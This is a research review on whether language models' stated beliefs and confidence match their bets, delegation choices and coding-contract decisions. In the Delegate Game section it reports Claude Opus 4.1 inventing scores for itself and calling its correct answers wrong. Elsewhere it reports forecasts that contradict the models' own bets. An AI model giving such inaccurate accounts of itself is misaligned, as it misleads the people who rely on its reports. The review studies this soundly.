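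Pal and colleagues first had the models bet on a fair coin to check that they could do the calculation. The market priced heads at 0.25 or 0.75, and each model bet under both kinds of utility. For example, a bettor with logarithmic utility should stake a third of its money on heads when heads is priced at 0.25. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash made the best possible bet all four times. GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small and Llama 3.1 8B always chose the right side but sometimes bet the wrong amount. Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side twice.

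On the Metaculus questions, the direction of the models' bets matched their beliefs at most 79% of the time, whatever the model, utility function or measure of belief. Several of the stronger models, including the GPT models, bet against their beliefs more often than with them. The amounts were also poor under logarithmic utility, where most models' bets were further from the best bet than if they had staked nothing or treated every question as 50–50.

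The models' bets were much more consistent with each other. For each model, the correlation between the directions it chose under linear and logarithmic utility was around 85–90%. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models act consistently, but not on the beliefs they report. Something stable probably drives the bets, but it need not be a second, unreported belief. The two betting prompts presented the same question at the same price, so a model that always bought the cheaper share would bet the same way both times without having any belief about the event.

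Some of the mismatch may come from how the researchers measured belief. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely and may answer only T or F should answer T every time. A model's probability of answering T can therefore be close to 1 when its belief is 0.70. At a price of 0.80, someone using the first figure should bet on the event, and someone using the second should bet against it. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that poor methods of extracting confidence may explain some of the inconsistencies. This problem does not affect the probabilities that models stated in words, which also failed to match the bets.

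In the betting prompt, the researchers also showed the model the market's price and then instructed it to form its own estimate before betting. They compared the bet with the belief they had elicited separately, so a model could have bet sensibly on a new estimate and still have counted as inconsistent. Moving its earlier estimate part of the way towards the market price would not change the right side to bet on, but reasoning afresh might.

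The coin check also cannot detect a model that bets on the outcome it expects and ignores the price, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely. The prompts had flaws too. According to the paper, they described the market as fair, but the printed versions describe it as inefficient. A worked example in the coin prompt recommends staking $13.30 on "no" where the formula gives $40, an error that could affect the size of a bet but not its direction.

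The result is good evidence that a model's stated forecast can be a poor guide to its bets. Most of these models date from 2024, and the newest two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about how often this happens with the models people use now.

Bets can also test whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent enough to count as one set of beliefs. If a model gives a 55% chance that a stock will rise and a 48% chance that it won't, an opponent can sell it both bets for a total of $1.03 and pay out exactly $1 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for Dutch books in 14 forecasts that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B made for each of 100 stock-days. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2% of the money staked, and it reached 1% on only six of the stock-days. Inconsistencies this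 small would seldom change whether the model's probability was above or below the market price.

### Testing stated beliefs without knowing the model's aims

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's stated beliefs with its actions without assuming what the model wants. If the probability a model states includes everything it knows about an outcome, then someone who already has that probability should not be able to predict the outcome any better by also seeing the model's choice.

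Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If 30% of each group turn out to be ill, the diagnoses added no information to the 30% estimate. If 45% of the first group and 20% of the second are ill, the diagnoses drew on information that the estimate left out. A strong aversion to missing the disease could make the model diagnose more people as ill, but it could not help the model identify which patients are ill.

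Yamin and colleagues ran the test on GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four diagnostic tasks. Two tasks used real data on heart disease and diabetes, and two used artificial cases of children with fever or persistent crying. For each of 200 cases per task, a model gave a probability in one conversation. In another, it diagnosed the condition as present or absent, or declined to decide.

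All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strict test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained a statistical predictor on the stated probability alone, then added the model's action as an input. Adding the action reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The reduction also varied by task. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 22% on heart disease and zero on diabetes.

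These failures do not show that the models were concealing what they knew. The probability and the action came from separate conversations that varied randomly, so each is a noisy reading of the same evidence. A second reading will usually improve a prediction even if the model is concealing nothing. Passing the test would not prove much either, since a model that states random numbers and acts at random would pass.

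For this reason, Yamin and colleagues added a second test of whether a model's choices shift towards those suited to illness as its stated probability of illness rises. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations. Six others were consistent with a weaker version of the pattern, and only one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, went against it. These results make stated beliefs look more reliable than the Metaculus bets did, because the stated probabilities were incomplete but usually changed in the same direction as the choices.

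Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, account for the noise in their analysis. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case, they used three prompts to ask the model how likely the event was and 13 to ask it for a decision.

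In four of the decisions, the model could accept or decline a bet that lost one point if an event did not occur and gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if it did. To maximise its average score, the model should accept a bet that gains r points when the event's probability exceeds 1/(r + 1), which is 33.3% for the smallest prize and 5% for the largest. Other prompts expressed the same four cut-offs as a direct instruction or as how bad one kind of mistake was relative to the other. A consistent model would therefore make the same choice in all three versions for each cut-off.

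Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers about a case imperfectly reflect one hidden number, a degree of belief. They used the three likelihood answers to predict the 13 decisions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the best models, one stated probability supplied more than 90% of the predictive power available from all the other answers.

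Weaker models were less predictable, and their cut-offs depended on the wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Such a model might give an event a 60% chance and still refuse a bet that is worth taking at any probability above 33.3%. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

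These findings soften Pal and colleagues' conclusion for strong recent models, but neither 2026 study repeats the Metaculus test. Ranking cases correctly is also easier than choosing the right side of a bet at a given price. A model that accepts bets only above 60% can rank every case perfectly while refusing many bets it should take. Risk aversion cannot explain the Metaculus results, because a cautious bettor stakes less but still chooses the side that looks underpriced.

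Smolin and Wilder also found a reason why a forecast and a bet from separate conversations might disagree. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Asking for the forecast and the bet after the same reasoning removes this source of disagreement. However, if the model can see its forecast when it bets, it may simply calculate the bet from that number, which any reader could do.

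Some disagreement may also arise because models fail to work out what a belief implies. Sun and colleagues gave models tables of data from which the correct probability could be calculated, then asked for a decision under each of nine penalties for error. Someone acting on a steady belief should switch from one action to the other only once as the penalties change, and the switching point reveals the belief. GPT-5.5 always had a single switching point with medium reasoning. Without reasoning, it had one in 82–90% of cases, depending on the task. Even when the researchers supplied the probability, GPT-5.5 chose the action implied by that probability only 87–90% of the time without reasoning, but did so reliably with reasoning.

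The same pattern appeared in a small study by Okcu, Wang and colleagues, *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026), in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigated a grid with walls. In three examples the researchers chose as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. On average, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better after it had reasoned than before. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also reports a gap between beliefs and actions in strategic games, including for beliefs the model had already stated.

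### What the published bets are about

The bets described so far are about events that do not depend on the model's own habits, such as whether a company reaches $100 billion in revenue. If a model's stated forecast disagrees with its bet, the forecast is a poor guide to whatever drives the model's choice. This matters for self-report because people naturally read "I'd say 70%" as a description of how confident the model is. But the disagreement does not show that the model lacks information about its own tendencies, because the task did not require that information.

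*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, December 2025), a pilot study, tested predictions about other models rather than world events. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predicted whether each of six other models would correctly answer each of 100 questions in mathematics and logic. The predicting models saw the questions and a short description of each model without its name. They staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each prediction at even odds, and learned the results after each round of 25 questions.

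Predictions with larger stakes were more often correct. Predictions with stakes of up to 1,000 units were right 74% of the time, and those with stakes between 10,001 and 40,000 were right 89% of the time. Of the 170 largest bets, 168 were correct.

It is less clear what the stakes measured. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the weakest managed 22%, so a bettor could do well by learning which models were strong, without judging each question. Bettors also had more money to stake in later rounds. Each started with 1 million units to spread over the first round's 150 bets, or about 6,700 per bet. By the last round they had an average of 4.3 million, or about 28,700 per bet. The accuracy of their predictions rose from 75% to 87% over the same period, as they learned from the results. Large stakes would therefore have gone with accurate predictions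 to some extent even if the bettors had spread their money evenly within each round. Todasco did not collect stated probabilities, so the study cannot show whether the stakes matched the probabilities the bettors would have given.

Some published tasks do concern the model itself. In one of Ackerman's games, a model can pass or answer, gaining a point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. Pal and colleagues tested whether models defended answers more often when they had more confidence in those answers. When the researchers measured confidence by token probabilities, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that the model always defended its more confident answers more often and −1 means the reverse. In these tasks, the model needs information about whether its own answer is right, whereas a bet on its own bias would require information about how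 it tends to choose when there is no right answer.

### An invented bet on the model's own habit

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model to pick heads 80% of the time when asked to choose heads or tails. (The experiment and its numbers are invented.) They confirm the rate with 1,000 fresh copies. In a new conversation, they tell the model that a copy of it is about to choose heads or tails, and that the model will win a point if it correctly predicts the copy's choice.

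A model that knows about its habit should say "heads" every time, which would win it 80% of the points. But the habit could carry over into the bet, as with the hiring assistant, and a model with no information about itself would then say "heads" 80% of the time. It would win whenever it and its copy said the same thing, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so a researcher who looked only at the score could mistake the habit for self-knowledge.

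Three changes to the bet help to separate the two:

- **Neutral labels.** The model answers K or M. One letter stands for "the copy picks heads" and the other for "the copy picks tails", and the researchers shuffle the meanings between trials. A habit of writing the word "heads" no longer produces a winning answer.
- **Reversed payoffs.** The model wins a point by naming the side that the copy does not pick. If it knows its habit, it should switch to tails and still win 80% of the points. If it only repeats the habit, its score falls to 32%.
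- **A different model.** The bet is about a model without this training, the same control as for the hiring assistant.

The table gives the share of answers that name heads, or the letter that stands for heads, under each of four explanations. It assumes that a model that knows about its own habit has no view about which side other models favour.

| What drives the answers | Original bet | Neutral labels | Reversed payoffs | Different model |
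|---|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of writing "heads" | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| A pull towards whatever stands for heads | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A belief that all models favour heads | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Knowledge of its own habit | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

No single change is enough. Neutral labels do not stop a model from betting on heads because it is drawn to the idea of heads, and reversed payoffs do not expose a general belief about language models. The change in the last column does expose such a belief, but it relies on an assumption about what the model expects of others. A safer version adds a second copy of the model, trained to pick tails 80% of the time. If both copies bet on heads when predicting themselves, a general belief is the likely reason. If each bets on its own trained side, and both make the same bet about a third model, information about their own habits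 explains the results much better than a general belief does.

Varying the price of a bet can show how much a model knows about its own behaviour. If yes-shares in "the copy picks heads" cost 0.60, a model that knows it picks heads 80% of the time should buy them, and with logarithmic utility it should stake half its bankroll. At 0.90 it should bet on tails instead. A model that knows only that it leans towards heads can't tell that 0.70 is a good price and 0.90 is a bad one.

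A model that reasons before it bets could also try out the choice, notice that it came up with heads, and bet accordingly. It would then name tails 80% of the time under reversed payoffs. The trial gives the model usable information about itself, but one trial is weak evidence of whether the rate is 60% or 80%, so the prices should distinguish a model that knows its rate from one that has only tried the choice once.

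The researchers would also need to check that the model is trying to win points, perhaps by mixing in bets with obvious answers, such as whether a copy will say that two plus two is four. Finally, they should offer it a bet on a real coin, because training may have changed what it expects of coins in general. If heads costs 0.60, a bettor that thinks the coin is fair should buy tails. If the trained model buys heads here too, its bets on its copy may come from a false belief about coins.

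## Choosing when to answer, delegate or change an answer

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that the probabilities large models gave to multiple-choice options roughly matched how often those options were correct. They also trained models to estimate, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. Researchers could therefore predict many of a model's mistakes from information inside the model. It was less clear whether models use this information to make decisions, which later experiments examine by letting them choose whether to answer.

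### The Delegate Game

In the Delegate Game, which Ackerman adapted from animal opt-out tests, a model answers each of a series of hard questions or hands it to a simulated teammate, aiming to maximise the number the team gets right. The prompt shows the model 50 earlier questions, its own answers to them, and whether the teammate got each one right. It does not show which of the model's answers were right, so the model has to judge its own ability some other way.

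Suppose the teammate is right 60% of the time. If the model has probability p of answering a question correctly, answering adds p to the team's expected score and delegating adds 0.60. The model should answer when p is above 0.60 and delegate when p is below 0.60. For example, it should delegate a question it has a 55% chance of answering correctly, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong.

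In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 50 questions and a 30% chance on another 50, while its teammate has a 60% chance on every question. The model would average 45 + 15 = 60 correct answers by answering everything, and delegating everything would also give 60. Under the rule, the model answers the first 50 and delegates the rest, which gives 45 + 30 = 75. Delegating a random half would still average 60, so the extra 15 correct answers come entirely from knowing which questions to delegate.

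To find out what each model knew, Ackerman first gave it all the questions in a baseline test with no teammate. Some came from GPQA, a set of difficult science problems, and others from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Each set had a multiple-choice version and a short-answer version. Ackerman then checked whether 17 models tended to answer the questions they had got right at baseline and delegate the others to a teammate.

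A model could produce this pattern just by delegating whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore used partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together when a third is held fixed. With a single control, the formula is

r(x,y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Here x is whether the model was right at baseline, y is whether it chose to answer in the game, and z is how easy the question looks. Suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.30, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with z. The partial correlation is then (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.07. In this example, how easy the question looks accounts for nearly all of the apparent self-knowledge. Ackerman's controls included the question's subject, its length, the share of its characters that were not letters and, for science questions, human ratings of difficulty. For models that return token probabilities,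 the controls also included the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many models still showed an effect after these controls, but it was weak. The largest partial correlation was about 0.3, and few models showed a reliable effect on all four question sets. Newer models generally did better.

Baseline correctness is a crude measure of what a model knows, because a lucky guess counts as knowledge. Ackerman also measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answer probabilities, which is zero when one option gets all the probability and highest when every option gets the same. With similar controls, the correlation between this entropy and the decision to delegate reached nearly 0.5 for the best model.

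Models did about as well on facts as on reasoning, and the answer format made no significant difference. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on 11 models, had found an apparent gap between the two. Eight models raised their accuracy by choosing which science questions to answer, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. The report attributed most of the gap to models delegating too much or too little, and to answers changing for the worse between the baseline test and the game.

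Only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team scored higher than either member would have alone, beating the better one by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. In most other cases, the team would have done better if the model had always answered or always delegated.

Poor self-knowledge is only one possible reason for bad delegation decisions. Some models seldom delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and GPT-5 was especially reluctant. When models chose to answer, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those in the earlier baseline test, so a sensible decision in the game could look like a mistake. Models also followed misleading cues. For example, several delegated more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at them.

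### The Second Chance Game

A model might have information about whether it can answer a question without having information about which answer it will give, just as a person can be sure they know a name but be unable to produce it. In Ackerman's Second Chance Game, a model sees a question from the baseline test again, without its earlier answer. The prompt states that the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not it was, and asks for a different one. To avoid repeating its answer, the model has to work out what it would have said.

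Models also change some answers merely because the prompt has changed. As a control, Ackerman repeated the questions with a neutral message telling the model that its response had been lost in transmission and that it should choose again. The score compares the two change rates:

normalised lift = (game change rate − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 52% in the game. Its lift is (0.52 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or 0.40. A lift of 1 would mean that it always avoided its earlier answer in the game. The best models in the study showed about half of the change that perfect self-knowledge would have produced.

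However, a model can have a high lift without self-knowledge. A model that picked one of four options at random would avoid its earlier answer 75% of the time, more often than any of the tested models did. Ackerman therefore considered three strategies that could raise the change rate of a model with no information about its earlier answer. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models whose answer probabilities were available.

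| Strategy | What should happen if a model uses it | Models it might still explain |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | Accuracy is no better than chance on questions the model first got wrong | None of those with a raised change rate |
| Choose an implausible option | The model picks its second choice from the baseline no more often than chance | DeepSeek Chat; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite with reasoning |
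| Add random noise | The model spreads its probabilities more widely than at baseline | Grok 3; Qwen 3; Gemini 2.0 Flash; Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning |

None of these strategies explains the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on either question set. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite without reasoning also passed every test on the science questions, but its change rate on factual questions did not reliably increase. According to the interim report, when GPT-4.1 changed a factual answer, it moved to its second choice 71% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from a random pick among the other three options. GPT-4.1 also became more certain during the game, which is hard to explain by added noise.

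All the models changed their answers more often when they had been uncertain at baseline. This fits badly with the idea that they foresee their answers, because a model that could do so should find it easiest to avoid the answers it is surest to give. Being told that an answer was wrong may simply lower the probability of the model's most likely option, which would change the answer only when another option was nearly as likely. A model could react this way to anyone's mistake. Telling it that a different system, one that tends to answer differently, had answered wrongly would help to show whether its changes depend on information about itself.

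In a later study, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 newer models with a different game. The model reads about characters who move objects between containers in a room. In one task, it earns a point for naming what is in a container, and it can ask a teammate first but loses half a point for doing so. If the model left the room while others were still inside, it should ask, because they may have swapped the contents. If it saw the final placement, it should answer without asking.

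A model that always asked or never asked would be right half the time. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better, although the most recent ones matched humans at judging what a teammate knew. With reasoning, several models also reached human level at judging what they themselves knew. All the necessary facts are in the story, so any careful reader could work out what the player had missed. The task therefore tests whether a model can infer its own ignorance from a text, and provides little evidence about whether it has access to anything private.

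### Forecasts and contracts for coding tasks

People who give a model a long task want to know beforehand whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks, which the models attempted separately. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities to tasks they could solve than to those they couldn't. More capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at telling which tasks they could solve. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

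In the second experiment, the model could accept or decline a contract for each task. A correct program earned $1 and a faulty one cost $1. To maximise expected profit, the model should accept when its chance of success is above 50%. Barkan and colleagues arranged the tasks so that each had an even chance of being one the model could solve. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The model received nine offers in a row and was told the result of each contract it accepted.

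Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and kept earning roughly nothing. Sonnet earned more because it began to act on differences that had been in its forecasts from the start, although it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

For example, a hypothetical model gets 100 contracts, of which it can fulfil 50. It forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of 50 contracts, of which it can fulfil 35, and 70% on each of the other 50, of which it can fulfil 15. Because both forecasts are above 50%, it accepts every contract and breaks even. With the same forecasts, it would earn 35 − 15 = $20 by accepting only the contracts at 90%.

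The third experiment tested ten models on 499 longer tasks, in which they had to fix problems in existing software and could take up to 70 actions. After each action, the model estimated its chance of success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and more slowly on those they would fail, so their forecasts separated the two better at first and then less well. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than those that didn't.

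The newest models in that study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Overconfidence is evidently not permanent. *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb* (Kirgis, 2026) describes tests in which GPT-5.4 and recent Claude models were underconfident when they rated their finished attempts at reasoning and web search problems. When GPT-5.4 gave itself a 25% chance of having succeeded, it had succeeded about 75% of the time.

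Servajean and Servajean (2026) point out in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a model's skill at a task limits how much information it has for judging its answers, which makes it hard to compare how well different models spot their own mistakes. To account for this, they calculate how skilled an ideal judge would need to be to produce the model's confidence ratings, then divide by the model's actual skill. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the available information. On three tasks about short sentences, the ratios for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium ranged from moderate to nearly 1. A weaker model that spots fewer of its mistakes may therefore still be making good use of the information it has.

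Servajean and Servajean also varied the stakes. When the prompt described one of two possible answers as risky, all three models shifted their decisions in the appropriate direction without being told to.

### Stated confidence and the decisions that follow

In the contract experiment, a model's stated confidence predicted its decisions well. Barkan and colleagues looked for a confidence cut-off, which could vary with the money the model had made so far, above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions.

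The models' cut-offs tended to be above the 50% chance of success that would maximise expected profit, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. With a 70% cut-off, for example, a 70% chance of gaining a dollar only just offsets a 30% chance of losing one, so the loss counts 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3, times as much as the gain. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided reasonably given their estimates of success, but that those estimates were too high.

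The decisions may have been better informed than this conclusion suggests. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 started declining more contracts, its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate. The data are consistent with loss aversion, but also with the model having learned from its failures to trust its forecasts less without lowering them. In the second case, its decisions would reflect doubt that was missing from its stated probabilities.

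Each model also wrote its probability and its decision in the same reply, so it could base the decision on the number it had just written. In Pal and colleagues' Metaculus study, forecasts and bets came from separate prompts and often pointed in opposite directions.

Ackerman compared models' choices in the Delegate Game with their ratings, given in separate prompts, of how confident they were that they would get a question right. The ratings followed surface signs of difficulty more closely than the choices did. In most cases, the choices were more closely related to the model's baseline uncertainty than the ratings were. When asked directly about their confidence, models thus seem to rely more on how hard the question looks, which would be a reason to trust the choice over the rating when the two differ.

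Explanations can be even less reliable. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes explained its decisions in the Delegate Game when the prompt did not forbid it. It had never seen its score on the practice questions, but it claimed in one run to have got 22% right and in others 64%. In another run, it described the same 32 correct answers as 32 wrong ones and concluded that it was no better than its teammate. It then chose to answer because delegating offered no advantage.

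Stated confidence can contain information that token probabilities miss. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer. The models then saw the same questions with an option to abstain. The ratings were worse than token probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities, the ratings helped predict when a model would abstain.

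### Hard-looking questions and known weak subjects

A student can skip questions that look hard, or skip every chemistry question after years of poor marks in chemistry, without checking whether an answer comes to mind. A model could do the same. It can judge how hard a question looks without using any information about itself. Knowing its weak subjects is a kind of self-knowledge, but an outsider could learn the same thing from the model's test results.

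The contract experiment is particularly open to this objection. Barkan and colleagues built it from 271 programming tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that none had. The split between solved and unsolved tasks was therefore the same for every model, and anyone good at spotting difficult programming tasks could have made money. The results show that some models can learn to be more cautious, but they provide little evidence that models have information specific to themselves.

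The Delegate Game has better controls, though they cover only the cues that Ackerman thought to measure. Ackerman concedes that developers may have trained some models to know their strong and weak areas. Such training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because models from many developers succeeded, and they did equally well on obscure facts, which the training is less likely to cover.

Kumaran and colleagues offer stronger evidence against the explanation that models rely on simple cues. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of 1,000 factual questions, all of which had a correct answer among the options. To measure how hard each question was for GPT-4o, the researchers had it answer the question 20 times with the options in different orders. They also measured features of the question's wording and how easily relevant outside information could be found. GPT-4o's confidence in its original answer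 had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as any of these. If the model were relying on a fact such as "I am bad at dates", the question's difficulty should have predicted abstention better. Still, confidence alone predicted abstention only modestly, scoring 0.11 on a measure where 1 would be perfect.

The same team then changed the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model worked on new questions. The abstention rate ranged from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This shows that this activity affects abstention. It is weaker evidence that the activity represents confidence in an answer, because the team defined confidence as the probability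 of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. The intervention may therefore have partly pushed the model directly towards or away from abstaining.

A model may also use both learned facts about its performance and a more general signal. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, 2026) trained ten fairly small models to predict their accuracy on questions before answering them. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training set, but the researchers read this prediction from inside the model instead of asking for it.

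Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with accuracy and with consistency to find out what the models had learned. Consistency is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, so it differs from accuracy when a model reliably picks the same wrong answer. On questions similar to the training set, the predictions followed accuracy. On less familiar questions, they followed consistency, so the models gave high ratings to errors they made confidently. One Qwen model's predictions had correlations of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics. On arithmetic similar to its training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

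Yax and colleagues compare the first ability to that of an outsider who has watched the model answer similar questions. This ability, which matches the objection about weak subjects, did not carry over to distant topics, but the consistency signal did. A model that chooses well across unfamiliar subjects may therefore be using how consistent its own answers are, although this cannot help it detect confident mistakes. These models were specially trained, so the result shows what models can learn, and the models in Ackerman's games, which had no such training, may work differently.

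### Whether another model could tell just as well

Even a signal inside a model that predicts whether it will answer correctly may reflect only a good understanding of the question. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a model's internal activity. One probe used Llama's activity, for example, after it read a question to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. Another used the activity of a different model, such as Gemma, after it read the same question to make the same prediction about Llama. If Llama's activity contains private information about whether it will be right, the first probe should do better.

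On the full sets of questions, it generally didn't. But the three main models' results matched, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. When two models agree this often, a probe that predicts whether Gemma will succeed is usually right about Llama too, which could hide any private information Llama has. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions one model got right and the other got wrong.

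On those questions, a model's own activity gave better predictions than the other model's, for all three models and all three sets of factual questions. The advantage was small, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the other model's score and a perfect one. It was absent early in processing and grew later, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has retrieved a particular fact. There was no advantage on mathematics, perhaps because the difficulty of a mathematical problem depends mostly on the problem, whereas two similar models can easily have learned different facts.

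The result suggests that models have some private information about which facts they know, even though selecting these questions puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. Any sign that Gemma will succeed now predicts that Llama will fail, but such a sign would itself be information specific to Gemma.

The probes show what information researchers can extract from a model, but the model may not use that information when deciding whether to answer. If it does, the findings suggest that it would have only a small advantage over an outsider in something like the Delegate Game. An outsider who was good at judging difficulty could probably make most of the decisions just as well. The model's advantage would come mainly from facts that it knows and similar models don't, or that they know and it doesn't.

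## Describing habits that training has planted

To describe one of its habits, such as a preference for risky bets, a model needs information about how it tends to behave across many cases, which it doesn't need when deciding whether to answer a single question. The clearest evidence on whether models describe their habits accurately comes from habits that researchers have planted through fine-tuning, because the researchers know the correct description in advance.

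### Why planted habits make a clean test

The training examples show the habit without naming it. For example, a model might be trained on thousands of risky choices but never on a sentence saying that it prefers risky options. Its original training text could not reveal which habit an experimenter would later plant. If the model describes the habit accurately in a new conversation, the description must therefore come from what fine-tuning did to the weights or be a lucky guess.

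Researchers can ask the model the same questions before fine-tuning to see how often it would be right by guessing. Planting a habit chosen at random, or opposite habits in two copies of the model, makes guessing useless. Researchers also need to measure the model's behaviour after fine-tuning, because training may plant only part of the intended habit.

The habit may also affect the model's answers about itself, as in the invented heads-or-tails bet. Fine-tuning that makes a model pick risky options could make it more likely to use the word "risk" in whatever it writes, including those answers.

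### Reporting random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos, and Thor between two refrigerators. A character's options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. They scored an option by multiplying each attribute's value by its weight and adding the results, and the character picked the option with the higher score.

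Suppose, using invented numbers and only two attributes, that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. Condo A scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area, on scales from 0 to 1, so its total is 72 − 20 = 52. Condo B scores 0.4 and 0.1, for a total of 32 − 4 = 28, so Macbeth picks A.

Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 such choices for each character, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and calculated the weights that best explained these choices. The calculated weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models considered further pairs of options and reported only how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

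These reports correlated 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o mini) with the weights that explained the models' choices. Reports from the untrained models correlated only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same weights, so common sense about what people want in a condo cannot explain the result. The reports were still far from exact, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights.

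The models reported their weights more accurately after practice. The researchers trained each model to give the correct weights for half the characters and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters, whose preferences nobody had planted, they rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The improvement on new characters is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because unplanted preferences tend to follow common sense, and the training may have taught the models to express common sense in numbers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, so researchers should measure the choices again afterwards.

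Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. The fine-tuning that planted the weights may also have planted a tendency to report them. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) consider the controls against guessing strong, but add that the reports may draw on stored self-knowledge rather than on monitoring the decision as it happens. Stored information still counts as self-knowledge if the model can use it.

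It is also unclear whether the models were describing their own preferences or a character's. A model could learn what Macbeth wants from 50 of his choices, then use that knowledge both to choose for him and to describe him. To check this, researchers could train a model on choices that it reads about but never has to make, then see whether it reports the preference weights equally well.

### A single vector that makes a model call itself risk-seeking

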